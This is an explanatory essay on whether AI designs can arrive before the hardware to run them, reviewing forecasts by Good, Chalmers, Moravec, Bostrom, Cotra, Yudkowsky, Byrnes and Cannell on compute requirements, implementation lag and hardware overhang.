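# Whether AI design can outrun the hardware needed to implement it, and what that means for the time before human-level AI

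## Designing an AI and being able to run it

Running an artificial intelligence requires a design and a computer powerful enough to run it. These may arrive at different times. The implementation lag is the time between having a workable design and having a machine that can run it. The lag might be decades or zero, and its length affects how suddenly very capable AI would appear and how long people would have beforehand to make it safe.

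Much of this discussion starts from an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

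The argument goes from designing better machines to having them without accounting for the need to build them. A design for a smarter machine has to run on hardware before it can think. If it needs more hardware than exists, or a kind that nobody makes yet, that hardware has to be built first.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010), and his version has a place where this step could go. He writes that the explosion follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". Each machine in his sequence creates a significantly more intelligent successor, "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything, such as a war, that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create others. In a footnote he adds that resource limitations could count either as unfavourable circumstances or as a lack of capacity, and that the difference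 hardly matters for his purposes. It matters a good deal for timing. If a shortage of chips is only an unfavourable circumstance, his conclusion survives but gives no date. If it is a missing capacity, a machine with a brilliant design and nothing to run it on cannot yet create its successor, and the sequence stops until the hardware exists. His case for a quick sequence also rests on an extra premise, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

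Chalmers discusses a related argument, the "speed explosion", which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The effect of ignoring manufacturing time is easy to calculate in this case. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that human-level AIs take over the design of processors. After one doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total stays under four years however many doublings there are. Now suppose that manufacturing takes up one of the original two years and doesn't speed up when the AIs do. Ten doublings then take about twelve years, and every further doubling takes at least another year. The fixed year is invented for the example, but Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), thinks it highly unlikely that the "generation time", the time for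 one round of improvement, could shrink to almost nothing.

### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in operations. AI developers use training compute to build a model, the program that results when a computer adjusts a large set of numbers to fit data or feedback. They use inference compute to run the finished model.

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow step by step, and an AI design consists largely of algorithms for learning and for using what the system has learned. Some algorithms reach the same result with far fewer operations than others. Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Developers can therefore close a gap between a design and the available machines either by getting more hardware or by finding an algorithm that does the same thing with less compute.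 Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define hardware advances as increases in the quality or quantity of the machines used to develop and run AI, and software advances as improvements in the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research and development.

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though Chalmers requires only that it be at least as intelligent as an average human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field, including the design of AI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields. He doesn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences,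 because they do much worse than one human brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Friendly AI theory is the older name for a theory of how to build advanced AI whose goals are safe for people. The term "Friendly" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* uses it to mean benevolent and describes the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce such an AI. Most researchers now call the problem alignment.

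### Two different lags

Discussions of AI and hardware often run together two lags that have little in common.

One lag between designing an AI and being able to run it would come before human-level AI, when human researchers have a design that works but no machine big enough to train or run it. Their situation is hardware-limited, meaning that too little compute is the last obstacle. If there is already enough compute and missing ideas are the last obstacle, the situation is software-limited, and this lag disappears because the design can be run as soon as somebody finds it.

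The other lag would come after human-level AI, if a superintelligence designed a better successor but could not yet run it. The superintelligence may think far faster than any human team, but factories would still need their usual time to produce hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use improved software for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. So this lag would arise only if the successor needed hardware that nobody had yet.

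Researchers disagree about how often that would happen. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's later work on superintelligence, concludes that changes to algorithms alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion. It argues that to predict better, a system needs above all faster hardware and better data, and that the difficulty of getting them depends on the system's surroundings as well as its intelligence. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought responds to sceptics who question whether AI systems could build better chips fast enough. It argues that the systems might become dramatically more capable on the chips they already have. This would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI methods at an accelerating rate while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The main disagreement is over how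 far designs can improve before they need new hardware.

The length of the earlier lag may affect the later one. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which reports on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, the researcher Anders Sandberg asks how much computing power will be left over when the first human-level AI runs. If hardware was the last obstacle, the first system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, and the growth of hardware will limit any intelligence explosion. If ideas were the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving beyond what the new design requires. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would allow many or faster copies to run at once.

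I think would be wrong here.

*[Correction: the one-line paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.]*

The part of that argument about limited hardware looks weaker if training a system takes far more compute than running one copy, because the machines that trained it can then run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, the compute one leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming each system needs about as much compute to run as current ones do.

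### How long the wait for hardware lasts

A short formula gives the length of the lag before human-level AI. Let G be the factor by which the required compute exceeds what is available, h the factor by which available compute grows each year, and s the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. After t years the available compute has grown by hᵗ and the requirement has fallen by sᵗ, so the gap closes when hᵗ × sᵗ = G. Taking logarithms gives

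wait = ln(G) / (ln h + ln s)

With no gain in efficiency, s is 1 and its logarithm is zero, and hardware growth has to close the whole gap.

Suppose a design needs 1,000 times more compute than anyone has. If compute doubles every two years, h is about 1.41 and the wait is about 20 years. If compute grows 5x a year, the wait is about 4.3 years. If efficiency also rises 3x a year, the gap closes at 15x a year and the wait is about 2.6 years. These rates are round numbers used to illustrate the arithmetic.

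| Yearly growth | Wait if G = 10 | Wait if G = 1,000 | Wait if G = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every two years | 6.6 years | 19.9 years | 39.9 years |
| Compute grows 5x | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Compute grows 5x, efficiency 3x | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of G, so an error in G changes it by fewer years when growth is fast. Underestimating the requirement tenfold adds more than six years to the wait in the top row and less than one in the bottom row.

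Bostrom's paper contains an early forecast of this kind. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. His estimates for the human brain ranged from 10¹⁴, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had derived from the retina, to 10¹⁷, based on counts of neurons, synapses and signals. With speeds doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. With s set to 1, the formula gives dates within about two years of his. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the low figure by October 2005, within the period he forecast. Human-level AI did not follow, and in 2008 Bostrom noted that no major breakthrough seemed to have occurred.

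The formula could not have predicted that, because it applies only to a design that researchers already have and recognise as correct. It does not include the time they need to find one. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine a common argument that relies on a guess about this time, which is that the software will probably follow within two decades once human-level processing power is cheap. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, so researchers might learn that a design was right only after they had the compute to run it, and would see the lag only in hindsight.

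Using the formula also requires knowing how much computing power the AI needs. Bostrom's two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, which adds ten years to the wait if speeds double annually and fifteen if they double every 18 months. In 2005 he added that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail in Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times his high estimate.

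The remaining assumption is steady growth, which has not always held. According to Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes, the computers in advanced AI and robotics systems stayed at about one million instructions a second for several decades because spending on each machine fell as fast as computing power per dollar rose. Researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. For them, h was close to 1 despite the improving hardware. "Available" therefore has to mean available to the people with the design, and Bostrom allowed up to ten extra years for general AI researchers to get machines as powerful as the best supercomputers. The formula fits the lag after human-level AI even less well, since a superintelligence's own work would change h and s.

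There are three main views of what will happen before human-level AI. The first is that researchers will know how to build such an AI before anyone has the compute for it. The second, which Chalmers held in 2010, is that enough compute will already exist when somebody finds the right algorithms. The third is that neither ideas nor hardware can get far ahead of the other, because researchers can find and test good designs only by running them on powerful machines.

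## The view that hardware arrives last

The first view owes most to Moravec (1998), who argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. If he is right, anyone who knows how much computing a human mind takes can estimate when human-level AI will arrive from a chart of computer prices.

Moravec's main evidence is that AI researchers' computers stayed at about one million instructions a second (1 MIPS) for a long time. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while in his view AI made little progress. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. In forty years, chess programs went from playing atrociously to beating the world champion. He credits a handful of good ideas and a ten-millionfold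 increase in the number of move sequences the machines could search. After 1990, the power available to ordinary AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and during that time machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

Another argument comes from evolution. The blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (Bayesian Investor, 2017) points out that animals' scores on the best cross-species intelligence tests rise with the logarithm of brain size. Gorillas and orangutans already spend eight or nine hours a day finding food, which suggests that primates evolved the largest brains they could feed. On this view, humans run much the same general-purpose algorithms as other large primates, on more hardware. But the post also says that humans outsmart other apes mainly because they can build on each other's knowledge, which is at least partly a matter of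 software.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec's method starts with an estimate of the brain's computation. He used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is fairly clear and robot vision programs do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

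100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or about 1,000 for each neuron. Moravec admits that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was estimating what very efficient programs would need to reproduce the work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

He checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. No independent evidence establishes that fraction, so the check shows only that the estimate isn't absurd.

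Bostrom reached his higher figure by counting signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together to send one message. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed, Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample, because it is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own rough count, based on signals between small columns of cortical neurons, gave 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that counting signals measures activity, and that the amount of useful computation behind it could be very different.

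Nobody has settled this. In 2017, Bayesian Investor took the middle three estimates from the research group AI Impacts' collection, and they ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10²².

Moravec thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the computing power he estimated for a human brain. He didn't expect anyone to dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person, so he asked when enough computing power to match a brain would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. If the trend continued, the $1,000 machine would arrive in the 2020s. Bostrom's earlier dates are for the best supercomputers.

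Moravec did not separately calculate when the software would arrive, but he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. He expected the water to cover the highest peaks within another half century, around 2048, which is some two decades after the cheap hardware. Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would need fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain's learning rules and initial structure for programmers to copy them.

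He thought the task was manageable because the same brain tissue seems able to learn very different jobs. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that tissue became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The genes may therefore specify rather little of the adult brain's organisation, which would leave researchers less to discover.

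Bostrom was less hopeful about backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks by passing errors back through them. He thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest models, so he underestimated an algorithm that already existed. Bayesian Investor quotes the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who later listed four things that had held such networks back. Computers were millions of times too slow and labelled datasets thousands of times too small, but researchers had also chosen poor starting values and the wrong mathematical function for the artificial neurons. The hardware view explains the problem of slow computers very well, but it hardly explains the poor starting values and the wrong function at all.

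### How the early forecasts fared

Moravec had been making forecasts of this kind since the 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) describes how they changed. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort the size of the Apollo programme could link enough chips to match it in about ten years. By the end of the decade he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories put in. In the mid-1980s he raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹³ and forecast a $10,000 computer of that power by about 2020 or 2030. He got the 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

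So his date moved roughly four decades later, while his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. At one doubling every one to two years, the higher estimate explains only 7 to 13 years of the delay. Most of the rest came about because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a special machine, so even a forecast based only on hardware depends heavily on budgets.

Hardware did become cheap. Bayesian Investor put the price of 10¹⁶ operations a second at about $1,000 an hour in 2015 dollars. At the same rate, Moravec's 10¹⁴ would have cost about $10 an hour, less than many skilled workers earn. Moravec had written that humanlike machines would make economic sense once they cost less than humans. By this reckoning, computing power had reached that point years before his $1,000 machine was due, but human-level AI had not arrived. Bostrom's fifteen years for neuroscience ended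 in 2012, also without human-level AI, although in 2008 he had put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

These missed predictions don't refute the claim that hardware limits the pace of AI progress, because both men might have underestimated the computing power required. But if forecasters can raise their estimate of the brain's computing power whenever a predicted date passes, the method can't predict when human-level AI will arrive.

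Hanson had already found a different weakness in 1998. Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because processor speed limited them. Those researchers preferred problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to bring progress on them. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needed enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge.

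Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, a funding agency could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through the idea with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, AI arrives in year 20, when an ordinary workstation is powerful enough. If the agency keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14.

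Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. If adding researchers never became less efficient, he noted, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. In other words, if ideas take no time of their own, research done before the hardware arrives is wasted. Moravec claimed only that computing power was the pacing factor under the conditions of the time, and he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more of it.

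### From running a brain to training one

Training a mind may take a far more powerful computer than running one. Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robots' own computers, but his dates were for running the finished program. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the most detailed later version of the hardware view, made training the central question. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra associates with world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. Because TAI is defined by its economic effect, it doesn't quite match human-level AI.

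Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020 and a few years of work on them. Her basic formula is

training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute that the model uses in one second of experience at human speed. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience in each example. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. That could be about a second for predicting the next word, or years for running a company.

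Cotra's central values were 10¹⁶ operations a second for F, ten times her figure for the brain, and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If the model needs one example per parameter, training with a one-second horizon takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁰ operations. A one-year horizon multiplies this by about 30 million, to about 10³⁸. Cotra used a more careful rule for the number of examples, and her medians were about 10³¹ operations for short horizons and 10³⁸ for long ones. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty here, because many kinds of useful work might need only short horizons, while abilities that evolution selected over whole generations might need very long ones.

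These estimates start from the size of the brain and the training needs of existing networks. She presented them alongside others that start from other biological facts, and called them all "anchors".

| Anchor | What it takes as the guide to training | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ |
| Neural network | A roughly brain-sized network that learns as existing networks do | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
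| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and a long horizon | about 10³³ |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The genome figure is a rough calculation from Cotra's inputs, again with one example per parameter. The others are her medians.

The highest row is 10¹⁴ times the lowest, a wider range than the disagreement over the brain itself. Cotra weighted the anchors unequally and, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gave the lifetime anchor only 5%. One of her reasons was that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had already been trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, yet was nowhere near transformative. Another was that several companies could have afforded a training run the size of the lifetime anchor and would have had every reason to try it.

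Cotra then projected how fast spending, chip prices and algorithms would close the gap, and combined the anchors into one forecast. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives that forecast as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, both Moravec's version and Cotra's. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Researchers can graph the first, but they have no comparable graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of any one is enough to spoil the forecast.

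The gap G in the wait formula then changes over time, and nobody can measure it. Yudkowsky thought that people who really understood intelligence could build a mind that used fewer operations than the brain, because evolution is a poor engineer and because neurons are so slow that the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in far fewer steps, one after another. People who understood too little might fail with any realistic amount of hardware. The human brain shows how much computation one design needs, but evolution reached that design by a route engineers are unlikely to follow.

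His cautionary example was Moravec, who he said had forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec's defenders replied in the comments on the essay that he had misread the 1988 book, which forecast only when the necessary computing power would exist. Moravec expected it before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer, and they said he saw this hardware as a condition for serious research to begin. Moravec's own recollection in 2004 is similar. His defenders also noted that the current AI boom is very compute-intensive and began at roughly the level of compute he had pointed to, though years later than he expected. Since compute had grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers, they thought it reasonable for a forecaster to give it the most attention.

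I think this is a fair defence of Moravec as a guide to the right few decades. It doesn't answer the objection about dates, because Yudkowsky said no graph could show how many years would pass between having the hardware and knowing what to do with it.

In Cotra's defense, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions that her report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will come about. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics have found but still values the method for setting bounds. An upper bound is much easier to defend than a point estimate, because if some very large amount of compute would be enough even with the ideas of 2020, better ideas can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra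 did.

### The forecast after six years

The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's projections with later data. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who took his figures from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to rise by about 30% a year, but Epoch found that it had tripled each year.

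Growth in "effective compute" is the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6x a year, while the later data gave 10.7x. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the difference comes from algorithmic efficiency growing faster than Cotra assumed.

Her figure rested mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but had no such target for a system that nobody had built. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is faster at the frontier. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

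The effect on the dates is large. The table below starts from the 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and shows the year in which effective compute reaches each of Cotra's medians. It is much simpler than her model because it holds growth constant. In the last column, compute growth slows in 2027 to one doubling every two years, while efficiency keeps tripling.

| Median to reach | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year | 10.7x, then 4.2x from 2027 |
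|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁷ | 2027 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon, 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Neural network, long horizon, 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 | 2044 |

Faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter less. The short-horizon and evolution anchors are 18 years apart at the old rate and about 9 at the new one. A slowdown in compute growth would move them further apart again, and would matter mainly if the true requirement is high. Limits on chips and power could cause such a slowdown, and efficiency gains might then slow too if researchers had less new hardware for experiments. The lifetime anchor's median date has already passed on the later data, but Astral Codex Ten still treated human-level AI as yet to come in 2026.

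More elaborate models have moved in the same direction. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI helps speed up its own development, and its median forecast was 2043. Crox replaced the original growth rates with Epoch's and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, except those from people who expect the present approach to fail.

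Forecasters can now also measure what the models do. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. The forecasting group AI Futures has guessed that AI would need to manage tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. I'm not sure this follows, because Cotra's horizon describes the examples needed in training, while METR's describes the tasks a finished model can do. A model trained largely on short examples may be able to do much longer tasks.

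Astral Codex Ten finds that Yudkowsky's criticism has held up in part. He expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant, but none has so far, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed it would. He also argued that AI would probably come before 2050, because researchers would look for a faster route if the existing one was going to take that long. That forecast now looks better than Cotra's. Her median seems to be about twenty years too late, and most of the error came from underestimating how quickly researchers would find better algorithms.

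## The view that the ideas arrive last

Cotra's estimates assumed methods close to those of 2020. People who expect the ideas to arrive last ask how little compute human-level AI would take with much better methods. If developers already have that much compute, human-level AI is software-limited. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected that software was the bottleneck.

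### Human-level AI on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues in detail for a low hardware requirement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means human-level AI, but Byrnes uses it for AI that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He estimates what hardware it would need after people have known how to build it for about three years and have made it more efficient in that time. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He is 85% confident that a gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

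He starts from the brain's own computation, which he treats as an upper bound. Nerve cells pass signals to one another across connections called synapses. A report by Joe Carlsmith had put the number of these signals at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each. Byrnes argues for the lower part of both ranges. He thinks the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, that each carries a signal about once every ten seconds, and that one operation per signal is enough:

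10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second

To be safe, he uses 10¹⁴ operations per second, which was also Moravec's figure. The graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³. Bostrom's 10¹⁷ is higher mainly because he assumed a thousand times as many signals per second at each synapse.

Byrnes expects another large reduction in the computing power needed, perhaps a hundredfold, because engineers who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly for a chip without simulating nerve cells. He admits he has no justification for that figure. He draws a comparison with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt to imitate it perfectly needed a 3,000-megahertz PC, but less exact programs played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

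Some intellectual work may need much less computing power than a human brain has. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who pointed out in 2018 that a network far smaller than an insect's brain can play chess better than any human. People used to think that chess demanded all of a person's intelligence. Christiano said that science clearly makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

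The computer also has to store the AI's knowledge. Byrnes guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He thinks GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and contains about 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person. That implies about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 for all of it. Since the card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, it could read everything a person knows about 100 times a second.

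Byrnes withdrew the 10-gigabyte figure in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He now feels comfortable only with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. He left his odds unchanged, but he had assumed a card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and an AI that needed close to 100 gigabytes would not fit on it.

His main remaining doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain much computation, and use extra hardware to make up for it for years. This might explain why the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for an AI that could pass a much easier test than his. A huge language model might pass that test by brute force, and so need more compute than a more capable AI whose makers understood more.

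Yudkowsky goes much further, claiming that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human researchers might eventually run one on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for these figures. He doubts that a 286 would be enough because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he cites another critic who calculated that the chip is too slow even to do a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed.

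Yudkowsky's general reasons for expecting a large saving are that neurons are slow and evolution's engineering is poor. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, quotes him as saying that a chip can perform a billion sequential operations per second and a neuron about 100, and that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires.

These claims are about what is eventually possible. Yudkowsky allowed human researchers a hundred or a thousand years to get close to the 1995 computer. Hardware could still determine when human-level AI arrives, because researchers with bigger machines might succeed much earlier with cruder ideas.

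### How much better than the brain a computer could be

Cannell thinks Yudkowsky and Byrnes both underestimate the brain. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts and the same cooling limits.

Part of his argument is about energy. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, called Landauer's limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. Cannell says that a practical device needs around 1 eV to erase a bit reliably, and that wires lose energy along their whole length. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each uses about 600,000 eV. A machine a million times more efficient would have less than 1 eV for each operation, which would have to cover reading a stored value, multiplying it and writing the result.

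In a reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil argues that most of this energy use comes from engineering, not the laws of physics. A machine could in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000 eV, and moving data need not use any energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which can't recover that energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

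Physicists have expressed different views on the brain's efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert reasoned that because the brain uses so much energy, evolution had presumably optimised it heavily. Both could be right, since evolution may have made the brain very efficient for something built from living cells but still left it far from the physical limit.

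The timing of human-level AI, though, depends less on the energy each operation uses than on how many operations thinking requires. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's reply similarly argued that Yudkowsky expects an AI to find better algorithms, which save computation without changing the chip. Cannell thinks a dramatically better design is unlikely, because evolution found similar neural circuits in several distant lineages over hundreds of millions of years, and human researchers have now arrived at neural networks as well. He concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. It also doesn't rule out savings on tasks such as science, which evolution never selected for directly.

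Cannell's objection about memory is a stronger argument against a gaming PC being enough. In the brain, each synapse stores a value and computes with it in the same place. A graphics processor, or GPU, has to fetch values from separate memory, and it reaches full speed only when it can use each fetched value many times. Cannell told Byrnes that 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second would need about 10¹⁴ bytes a second from memory. The RTX 4090 delivers 10¹², so one brain-sized model would need about 100 of them.

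Byrnes doesn't accept that an AI has to copy the brain's wasteful way of storing information. He roughly estimates that GPT-3 does about ten times as much thinking per operation as the cortex. For this estimate, he treats one forward and backward pass through the network as equivalent to a human thought lasting about a third of a second, which is a loose comparison.

Even if Cannell is right about memory, the hardware exists. In *Brain Efficiency* he writes that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in roughly a month, for about $1 million, and run about 1,000 copies on the same machines. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether one mind needs a single gaming PC or a room full of them, but both think the missing part is knowledge.

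Training changes this picture only if it takes much more compute than they expect. Cannell estimates that training takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, based on the number a brain performs in about 32 years, and thinks OpenAI may have used 10²⁵ for its language model GPT-4. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, estimates that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. If the human ratio applied to AI, gaming PCs could train an AGI as well as run it, although one PC working at human speed would take 20 years.

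This comparison with a human lifetime is probably the best evidence that ideas are the last obstacle. By 2023 developers had apparently spent as much computation on one model as a brain performs while a person grows up, without getting a human-level system. A person's genes might carry the results of a much longer search by evolution, in which case a lifetime's computation is too low a target. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could work out what the genes contribute by trial and error, but nobody has done it. Developers have since increased compute and improved their methods together, so later progress doesn't show how much each contributed.

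### Hardware overhang and a sudden start

If the ideas arrive last, there will already be a hardware overhang when they do. Shulman and Sandberg began their argument about this with the forecast that human-level software will soon follow cheap hardware. In Sandberg's version, in *Why early singularities are softer*, the hardware arrives by about 2040, human-level AI within another 30 years, and an intelligence explosion by 2070.

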